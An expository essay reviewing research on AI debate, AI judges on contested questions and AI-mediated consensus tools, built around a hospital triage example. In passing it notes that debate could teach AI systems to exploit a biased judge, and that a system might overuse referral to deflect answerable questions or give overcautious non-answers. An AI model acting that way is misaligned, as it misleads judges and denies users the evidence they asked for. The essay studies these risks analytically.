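A debate could test the representative's principle in a similar way. Many health services let nurses advise callers by telephone to stay at home without having looked at them. A debater could ask whether the representative objects to that too. If not, the real objection may be that no human is involved, and having a nurse phone everyone the tool would send home might resolve it. The debate would then have made progress on a question of value without new evidence about the tool.

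The result may still depend on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, which could help a careful judge see past a bias but could also teach AI systems to exploit a biased judge. They suspect that debate works only with judges above some level of ability, though they call this an intuition. They hope to find or train "superjudges", much as researchers have identified superforecasters by checking predictions against events. But no event shows who was right about turning patients away, so researchers would have to pick judges by their record on factual questions and hope that the skill carries over to questions of value.

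Judges also differ in more than skill. A retired emergency doctor and a patient whom a hospital once turned away might both listen carefully to the same debate, reflect for a year and still disagree, in which case the choice of judge largely determines the verdict.

Irving and Askell expect such disagreements to survive even perfect reflection. They write mainly about one person's values because they consider that hard enough, so they do not settle whose reflection should count. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, they want the AI system either to choose an action that is reasonable on both views or to return the question to people for more deliberation. They think doing nothing in the meantime is usually safe. That may be true of a new and dangerous technology, but at the hospital, doing nothing leaves the emergency department crowded, which also harms patients.

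### How AI judges handle questions without a consensus

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested AI judges on about 900 two-answer questions that divide people. They drew the questions from ten datasets and, where a dataset recorded people's answers, generally kept only those on which no more than 70% had agreed. One is whether doctors should take a patient's bone marrow, which would paralyse that patient, to save others from a paralysing virus. Others are whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether parallel universes exist.

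Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each took three roles:

- **Answerer:** the model chose one of the answers or called the question debatable.
- **Judge:** the model read an argument for each answer. In one version it compared the two and could declare a tie. In another it scored each separately out of ten, and the researchers counted equal scores as neutral.
- **Debater:** two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

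The models were generally most neutral when answering questions. All of them took sides much more often when they compared two arguments side by side, but the results were mixed when they scored the arguments separately. Debate also made the models less neutral on nearly all the moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Among the exceptions, the smaller Llama model was more neutral about social norms after a debate.

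Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the neutrality of AI answers may be a façade. Alternatively, answering and judging may involve different questions. An answerer says whether an issue is open, while a judge who has to compare two arguments for accuracy and depth may reasonably prefer one and still think the issue is open, as judges at student debating competitions often do. Problems arise when someone treats the winning argument as the answer, or trains another model on the verdicts, because that model would learn the judge's leanings. In this study, the judges often favoured saving more lives in moral dilemmas and relied on constitutional precedent in disputes over American politics.

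The researchers also had each judge hear debates between other models. The share of ties barely changed, and they conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the share of ties could stay the same even if different sides won. But if the conclusion is right, these judges were not learning much from the arguments, which gives less reason to hope that debate leads a judge towards reflective equilibrium.

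Neutrality is not always the right response. The benchmark's questions lack a consensus for several reasons. Whether parallel universes exist is an unsolved question of fact. The bone marrow case is about values. In a third example, a father stops to help an injured stranger and is late to collect his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the father "caused" his son's injury, which is at least partly a question of definition. Radharapu and colleagues also mention drinking alcohol, which is legal in some countries and not in others, so a developer may want a definite answer for each country. A model that called every question debatable would get a perfect score for neutrality without distinguishing between these cases.

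### Why debate did better on COVID-19

Debate made biased human judges more accurate in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study. But the researchers had chosen 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, so the questions had answers.

An opponent is useful when an adviser is wrong. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, participants with mainstream views who had started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time. Debate also gave participants a better sense of how sure to be. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with a single adviser.

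GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. It picked the right side in 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates, about as often as the human judges did. In the other study, the researchers were worried that it picked a side. Picking a side can be a strength on a question of fact but a weakness on a question of value, so a test of AI judges has to record which kind of question each debate was about.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o descriptions of the human participants, with their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge as each of them. These imitations were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for the real people. But they gave the same verdict as the real person only about 66% of the time, and two independent judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time. The more accurate judge is preferable on a factual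 claim, but these imitations would be a poor replacement for a panel of citizens on the representative's question, where an imitation's only purpose is to judge as the person it represents would.

### Where the law expects AI to help

Courts decide questions of fact, definition and value in the same case, so the law is a useful place to ask which of these AI can help with. Niblett and Yoon's essay *AI and the nature of disagreement* divides lawsuits by whether the parties dispute what happened, which rule governs the case, or how a rule applies to the facts (as summarised in Vivo, Katz and Ruhl, 2024, *A complexity science approach to law and governance*).

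Niblett and Yoon expect AI to help most with applying a rule to agreed facts. Statutes and past decisions are public, so both sides can use a model to see how courts have treated similar cases, and one side may realise that it misunderstood its position. They expect less from AI when the parties dispute what happened, because the evidence is often private. They also doubt it will help much when the parties disagree about which rule should govern, because even a good prediction of how each rule would apply does not establish which one a court should use.

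This is a version of the remedy claim, and Niblett and Yoon argue for it without testing it. There is some evidence that AI can apply rules. Vivo and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered questions about American tax law that used invented facts and figures. It was highly accurate, though not as good as an expert tax lawyer. The study did not include disputes over evidence or over which rule governs, so it can't show that AI is worse at those. Newer models are better at legal reasoning, but reasoning alone can't establish what happened when there were no witnesses.

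Questions of fact look like the easy case in the experiments on AI debate because researchers give the debaters the evidence, but in a real dispute someone has to collect it first. Applying a rule may also be harder than it looks. If a law requires the hospital to take "reasonable care", a debate about applying it will soon become a debate about how much risk is acceptable.

### Why conflicting values leave something for people to do

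*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) offers a deeper reason to expect trouble with values. True statements about the world fit together. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris. A detective can catch lying witnesses because their story eventually contradicts something the detective knows. An AI system could in principle use these connections to fill gaps in what it has learned and to correct mistakes.

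Queloz draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict. If two factual beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but a person can be right that both honesty and kindness matter and still have to hurt a friend by telling the truth. The overridden value still matters, which is why people feel regret or apologise.

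This matters for debate because debaters win largely by exposing contradictions. In the dispute over the invoices, at least one total had to be wrong. But suppose a debater shows that the representative wants both shorter waits and a human to see every patient, and that the hospital can't afford both. The debater has found a real conflict but hasn't shown that either wish is an error, so a judge would be wrong to treat the conflict as a sign of bad reasoning.

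An AI system can help with a question of value by listing the values at stake. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that generates 100 considerations for a situation, filters them for relevance and labels each one as supporting or opposing an action. Someone then has to judge which considerations matter most, and Queloz argues that this judgement belongs to the person who has to act. Someone whom a model advises to become a philosopher instead of a consultant still has to decide whether to do it. Even a person who resolves always to follow the model's advice has to decide when and how to carry it out.

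This argument does not depend on the advice being bad. Queloz cites a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of an ethicist with a newspaper column. The argument does depend partly on pluralism. If all values came down to one, as utilitarians think, there would be fewer hard choices, though Queloz thinks the person acting would still have to make the final decision.

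The argument is also strongest for personal choices. When someone picks a career, part of the point is that the choice expresses who they are. But the hospital's managers are deciding for other people, and a patient might reasonably prefer a good decision to one that expresses the managers' character. Queloz's argument still implies that some identifiable person or body has to weigh the values and answer for the result, but it doesn't establish who that should be.

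### When should a system answer, and when should it refer?

Whether an AI has the right to decide a case is a question of jurisdiction, and accuracy alone can't settle it. *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) notes that judges and legislators now openly say they use AI to draft opinions and shape statutes. Avery asks whether the results would deserve the standing of law even if AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. Someone can accept that an AI judge would reach the same verdict as a court and still deny that it has the right to give one.

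People's willingness to accept an AI adjudicator also seems to depend on the kind of dispute. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* reports this pattern in two separate samples. Acceptance doesn't create legal authority, but a procedure that the losing side rejects will not end many disputes.

An AI system can answer a disputed question if evidence or an agreed rule can settle it. If the people asking are entitled to decide but have to weigh conflicting values, the system can set out the positions and the reasons for them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses such tools for disputes over ending treatment. They would identify where patients and doctors agree, what divides them and which facts either side has wrong. If the people asking have no right to decide the question, the system can refer it to someone else.

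Unlike an ancient court that accepted a plea against jurisdiction, an AI adviser can say that a decision belongs to the regulator and still report what the evidence shows, because it makes no binding ruling.

AI companies' published rules for their models cover parts of this. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. It also says that models should help users make their own decisions without steering them. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the rules call refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So OpenAI prefers discussion to silence and leaves the verdict on contested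 values to the user. This works well for a personal choice. But if the user is the hospital's manager, the model should follow the manager's instructions under the chain of command, which doesn't establish whether the manager has the authority to approve the tool.

*Claude's constitution*, written by Askell and Carlsmith for Anthropic, generally ranks supporting appropriate human oversight above the model's own ethical judgement for now, because the model's values may be flawed. This limits the model's authority to overrule people, but it does not specify which humans should decide when the hospital and the regulator disagree.

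Published rules may also differ from how a system behaves in use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets developers and users override many of its defaults, so a company selling a debate system might be able to change how it treats contested questions. *SpecEval* (2025) compares a company's rules with both what its models write and how they judge. Checking both makes sense because Radharapu and colleagues found that a model can be neutral in one role and take sides in the other.

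### The four objections in a debate

At the hospital, a debate system could do something useful with each objection, but it should name a winner for only some of them.

| Objection | What a debate could do | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse: the tool misses more emergencies | Compare the trial results, once everyone has agreed on what counts as a miss | The debate's judge |
| The lawyer: the tool makes diagnoses | Compare what the tool does with the legal definition and earlier rulings | The judge provisionally, and a regulator or court if anyone contests it |
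| The patients' representative: nobody should go home unseen | Test the principle on other cases and look for a version of the tool that satisfies it | People who answer to patients for the decision |
| The official: the hospital may not decide alone | Find out what the law says about approval | Whoever the law names |

The official's objection is the hardest for a debate to resolve because it may apply to the debate itself. If the management picked the AI systems and the judge, the official has no reason to accept a verdict that the hospital has the authority to decide alone. The debaters can still quote the relevant law, which the official can check. If the law doesn't address the question, the official and the management may be arguing about who should have the authority, and a judge picked by the hospital is poorly suited to rule on that.

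The representative's case shows why a debate about values may need a different output. The hospital's board would learn little from a verdict of "the management wins". More useful findings would be that the representative accepts telephone advice from a nurse, that nurses could phone everyone the tool would send home, and that these calls would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save. The board would still have to decide whether the calls are worth that time.

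### When "not mine to decide" becomes an excuse

A system that can refer questions elsewhere can also use referral to avoid answering. Suppose the nurse asks whether the tool missed more emergencies than the nurses did, and the system replies that safety is a matter for the regulator. The reply is partly true, but the regulator needs the same figures the nurse asked for. A debater that is losing on the evidence has an incentive to deflect in this way, much as a Roman defendant with no other defence could turn to a technicality.

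Training might encourage a system to refer questions elsewhere when it could have answered them. In early tests, Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often picked a side when it had no neutral option, and that models seemed more inclined to stay neutral when they had one. A system with the option to refer questions might likewise overuse it, especially if the developer rewards caution. To detect this, a researcher could mix contested questions with equally heated ones that have known answers, such as the COVID-19 claims, and count every unnecessary referral as an error.

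The hospital could also require every referral to state who should decide and why, and to summarize the evidence on each factual question that person will face. A commenter on the blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* similarly suggested that AI answers separate facts from values instead of presenting "both sides". The hospital's requirement would also guard against the opposite mistake, in which the system declares the tool "safe" and so decides how many missed emergencies are acceptable. The system would have to report, for example, that the tool missed 9 of 400 emergencies and the nurses missed 14, and let the regulator decide whether 9 is few enough.

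## Does AI-mediated consensus finding reach the real disagreement?

A group without a judge can stop as soon as everyone accepts the same text, even if no one has found out what divided them. The best-known AI system for writing such texts is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

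### From five opinions to one statement

Each group, usually of five, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, normally with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible statements on the group's behalf.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
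4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that the group will see.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system writes new drafts in response, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

They never talk to one another.

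The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose five people at the hospital rank three drafts: adopt the triage tool, adopt it with a doctor reviewing every decision to send someone home, or reject it. Two people rank adoption first and rejection last, and two do the reverse. All four rank the reviewed tool second, and the fifth person ranks it first. If only first choices counted, the reviewed tool would come last with one vote. But it beats each of the other drafts three to two when they are compared in pairs, so the Schulze method picks it. The method can also choose a winner when no draft beats all the others.

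To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus if their group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

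The process also changed people's positions. Members rated their agreement with a simple claim, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after it. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that split 80% to 20% scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores did not change among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups seemed to converge in much the same way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be private mediation in general.

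The results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

Minority opinions were fairly well represented in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of a group's members on average, and Tessler and colleagues estimated that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first winning statement and 0.36 in the one revised after the critiques. But the estimate places every text on a single line from "agree" to "disagree". The nurse and the regulator's official could be at the same point on that line for unrelated reasons, and a statement could drop one of those reasons without affecting the estimate.

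### What exactly did they agree to?

The hospital's management and its four objectors would make a typical group of five, and the system might offer them this statement: "We support introducing the tool, provided there is appropriate human oversight." Each could understand "oversight" differently: the management as a monthly audit, the nurse as a nurse checking each case, the lawyer as a doctor signing off each case, the patients' representative as someone looking at the patient, and the official as the regulator's approval. All five could rank the statement first and then disagree as soon as the hospital drew up a staff rota.

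They could catch this in their critiques, where the representative could ask who will look at the patient. But a member who already reads the phrase the way they want has no reason to criticise it.

Some of the study's figures are consistent with this worry. After a round, participants said in 60.3% of cases that their view had not changed, and in 66.6% that the group's final statement expressed their view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of cases, a participant reported both. The system may have found better words for what they thought, or the words may have been broad enough to fit several views. The paper does not report asking participants separately what they expected the statement to mean in practice, a method researchers have used to find hidden disagreements in work meetings.

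Vagueness can't explain everything, because members' ratings of the simple claim also moved. But aiming for endorsement does not discourage vague wording that wins votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the DeepMind team's later assessment, acknowledges that with very large groups this aim might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

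People trying to win support behave similarly. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how much each of 90 people, interviewed earlier by an AI, would support each draft. Only some students could hear clips of the interviewees explaining themselves. The others saw only the distribution of predicted support, and one of them described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to raise the score.

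Both groups of students ended with predicted support of around 70% to 75%. Those who heard the reasons wrote statements that acknowledged other views more often (0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1) and felt they understood other people better. Their statements were not significantly more specific. One student realised that opposing racism and giving priority to local workers were "not mutually exclusive", which the support score alone could not have shown.

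*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compares popular and specific statements more directly. It tested ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations from Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Two AI judges estimated how often each agent's user would prefer the result to a baseline statement, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it.

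| Method | Preferred to baseline: GPT judge | Preferred to baseline: Claude judge | Actionable: GPT judge | Actionable: Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be as representative as possible and as actionable as possible at the same time. Being specific greatly reduced support in the GPT judge's ratings, but only slightly in the Claude judge's. No human rated the statements in this comparison, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

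A group's disagreement can also disappear before anyone combines the opinions, as happened on the site. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.745 against 0.649, where identical texts would score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion.

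### Compromise between a fact and a mistake

The Habermas Machine treats everything in an opinion as something to accommodate, including factual claims. Suppose the nurse writes that the tool misses half of all emergencies and the management writes that it misses 2%. Both might accept a statement that it "misses a significant number". But at least one of them is badly wrong, and a trial could establish which. Compromise makes more sense for the representative's dispute with the management over how much harm is acceptable.

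Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement if the opinions are ill-informed. Their online assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include. In the 2026 assessment, they explain that they deliberately set aside the quality of information to focus on combining opinions fairly. They suggest adding an AI expert that participants could consult, or letting participants challenge one another's factual claims in a side discussion. Either could help with the nurse's percentage, but only if someone first notices that it is a factual claim and that the group disputes it.

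An example in *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, shows how a reasonable compromise can leave the underlying question unanswered. Five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government raise turnout by other means, which none of the five had suggested. Four ended up agreeing that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth, who had stopped contributing partway through, still disagreed.

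The statement doesn't show why the fifth person wanted compulsory voting. If they wanted it only to raise turnout, the proposal might have won them over, given evidence that it would work, but if they thought that voting is a duty, the proposal didn't address their reason.

The system could instead produce statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", as the 2026 assessment proposes. Such a statement could set the agenda for a later discussion or support a meta-consensus. Members could endorse an accurate account of their disagreement as readily as a compromise. But the second model learned from rankings of the system's usual statements, so it might need new training to recognise when members would value this kind. Even then, "disagrees on Y" would name the subject of the dispute but not its type.

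### Who chose the question and the voting rule?

Much of the independent criticism concerns the aim of the system. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. He also objects that a language model wrote the questions and that the designers then removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. Screening questions is reasonable in an experiment, but in a real assembly, whoever screened them would decide what the public may deliberate about.

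The system has no procedure for a participant who raises this objection. If the question is "Should the hospital adopt the tool?", the official can write that the hospital should not decide alone, and the first model may add a clause about "consulting the regulator" to the draft. The official would then have contributed to a statement produced by a process whose authority they dispute.

The choice of voting rule raises a similar problem. In the earlier example, counting first choices would have put the reviewed tool last, while the Schulze method made it the winner. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand such design choices and think it more objective than it is. Any mediator makes choices like these, but the group can at least inspect a voting rule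 and ask for another one.

A more philosophical objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal for this kind of conversation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's point that Habermas himself did not want people to structure deliberation around consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* draws on Isaiah Berlin to argue that when values genuinely conflict, democracy can only manage the conflict openly and let today's losers try again. Tessler and colleagues' partial answer is that people may endorse a statement as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. That would be a good outcome at the hospital, but we can't distinguish it from a misunderstanding by the endorsement score alone.

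### Showing the disagreement with Polis

Other systems display where people differ instead of writing one text for all of them. On Polis, an online platform for large groups, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on the statements of others. The software works as follows:

1. It turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
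2. It compresses these rows into positions on a map, so that people who voted alike are close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into groups.
4. It picks out the statements that divide the groups and those that all the groups tend to accept.

The people at the hospital might vote like this:

| Statement | Management | Nurse | Representative | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital should adopt the tool | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
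| The tool misses more emergencies than nurses do | Disagree | Agree | Pass | Pass |
| Nobody should go home before a human has seen them | Disagree | Pass | Agree | Pass |
| The hospital may not decide this alone | Disagree | Pass | Pass | Agree |

A grouping algorithm would probably put the three objectors together, because their votes are similar. The sum of the squared differences between two people's votes is 2 for any pair of objectors and 10 for the management and any objector. Someone who looked only at the groups would see supporters and opponents of the tool, but the votes on each statement in the table show that the objectors do not share one another's reasons.

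Polis can therefore reveal the real disagreement if someone has submitted a statement that expresses it. Without the last three rows, the objectors' votes would be identical. A statement such as "The tool isn't safe enough" would not help much. People could reject it either because they expect fewer missed emergencies or because they are willing to accept more. Tessler and colleagues also note that voting on separate statements may miss the reasoning behind people's views.

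Polis does not label statements as factual or evaluative. A model or a moderator could add labels fairly easily, because each statement is short and the votes already show whether people dispute it. But those labels would not show why people reject a claim.

### Choosing several statements to represent a group

Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, also starts from opinions in people's own words, but produces a set of statements. Low and colleagues describe its purpose as representing those opinions proportionally. Suppose 100 staff and patients write about the triage tool and the hospital wants five statements, so that each stands for 20 people:

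1. A language model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly. It tries to make the rating of the least enthusiastic of the 20 as high as possible.
2. The algorithm assigns the statement to those 20 and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

If the model predicts ratings correctly and finds the best statement each time, this guarantees that whenever 20 people would all give some statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate that highly. Suppose 20 of the 100 care most about the regulator's role and would all rate a statement about it highly, but no other statement. At least one of them will then be assigned a statement they rate highly. A search for one widely acceptable statement does not guarantee this.

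The result shows which positions have substantial support, but readers have to work out where those positions conflict. "The tool must perform at least as well as the nurses" and "The regulator must approve the tool" could both be met, so their supporters may not disagree. If 40 people write only "Reject the tool", two of the five statements may be nearly the same, because the method cannot represent reasons that nobody gave.

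### Does it help to reflect with an AI first?

People might give better reasons in a discussion if an AI questioned them beforehand. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment. Of the 1,465 people recruited in the United States, 1,173 completed the study, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people on Medicaid (public health coverage for those with low incomes) to work or study, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

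Everyone first read a neutral introduction to the policy. For the next seven minutes, the three conditions differed:

- **AI reflection (128 groups):** participants talked to a chatbot about their view.
- **Written reflection (132 groups):** they answered similar questions alone in writing.
- **No reflection (131 groups):** they watched an unrelated video.

The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without any AI.

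The chatbot aimed to help people state their view and the main consideration behind it, recognise what they knew, did not know and were assuming, and understand how an opponent might reason. It was not allowed to argue for either side or try to make anyone less extreme. It could test an assumption by asking how the policy would work in practice, step by step.

A language model then scored the messages on seven aspects of good discussion, including whether people gave reasons, respected opposing arguments and looked for common ground. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

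| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views | Groups on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reflection against no reflection | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AI reflection against written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written reflection against no reflection | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The results in the first two rows are statistically significant, both for all groups and for groups with opposing views. This is good evidence that talking with the chatbot improved the discussion by this measure, and that simply spending time on the questions did not. However, Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the scorer, so the scores may be biased towards a style that the chatbot encouraged. A different model gave the groups similar scores. On a small sample, human ratings also agreed fairly well with the overall scores, but hardly at all with the scores for respect towards the groups that a policy affects.

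Other effects were small or absent. None of the seven aspects improved significantly on its own compared with no reflection. Just after talking to the chatbot, people reported slightly more empathy for opponents than those who had reflected in writing, and a slightly better understanding of opponents' reasons than people in either other condition. After the discussion, the conditions were similar on most of these measures. People changed their minds by about the same total amount in all three conditions, but more of the change came before the discussion for those who had used the chatbot.

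### Knowing, assuming and valuing

The chatbot's instructions asked people to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, which is not the same as separating facts from values. "Facial recognition is usually accurate" may be an assumption, but it is a factual claim. "People should not have to give up their privacy to catch more criminals" is a value, and a person may hold it after long thought, knowing exactly what the trade-off would be.

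Some conversations got closer to the real disagreement. A participant who supported the Medicaid requirement said that people who want government help should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the requirement would work, the participant realised that the argument was abstract, and later told the group that the logic was sound but that putting it into practice might cause several problems. Here the participant separated a principle from a prediction, which shows where the two sides might look for evidence. In the other example, a participant who opposed facial recognition began to acknowledge its benefits but remained just as opposed. Li and colleagues picked both conversations as illustrations and did not measure how often participants made such distinctions.

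One later analysis suggests that the chatbot improved discussions for some reason other than getting people to separate what they knew from what they assumed. Of the participants who reflected in writing, 41.7% explicitly admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of those who used the chatbot. Yet written reflection did not improve the discussion, and people who admitted a gap did not write better messages afterward. The chatbot may have helped because it led people to consider an opponent's reasons, or because they had to answer someone.

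### Adding a sorting step to one system

None of these systems classifies disagreements as questions of fact, definition, value or jurisdiction.

| System | What it does with opinions | What happens to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Combines them into one statement | Members can raise it in a critique, but the final statement need not mention it |
| Habermolt | Combines what AI agents write for their users | It may vanish when agents write similar opinions |
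| Polis | Groups people by their votes | Votes reveal it if someone has put it in a statement |
| Generative social choice | Selects several statements | It appears as separate positions, which may or may not conflict |
| AI-guided reflection | Leaves them to the participants | The group has to find it during the discussion |
| Agora | Predicts support and lets users hear reasons | Users work it out for themselves |

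The reflection experiment would be the easiest to adapt, because it already assigns people at random and controls the time they spend. In a new condition, the chatbot would ask each person what their view depends on. For facial recognition, that might be how often the software misidentifies people, what counts as a public space, whether privacy matters more than catching suspects, or whether the police, the state or Congress should decide. Each participant would choose the type of question that fits their main reason, and the group would see all three answers when the discussion began.

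The comparison groups would first see a one-sentence summary of each member's view, then have the original conversation with the chatbot. Without these summaries, the new condition might do better only because its members had learned something about one another in advance. A fair test also needs wrong labels, which could come from another group chosen at random.

The existing score would be a poor measure of success because it rewards reasons and courtesy even when the members are answering different questions. It would be better to measure whether members can correctly state one another's main objections, and whether new evidence is more likely to change people's minds if they had said their view depended on a fact.

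Such an experiment would have to be large. The original experiment had about 130 groups per condition, enough to detect a difference of around 0.3 standard deviations. Both conditions in the new comparison would include a helpful chatbot, so the difference between them would probably be smaller. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many groups, or more than 500 per condition. Recruiting only groups whose members hold opposing views would help, because reflection made no difference to groups that already agreed.
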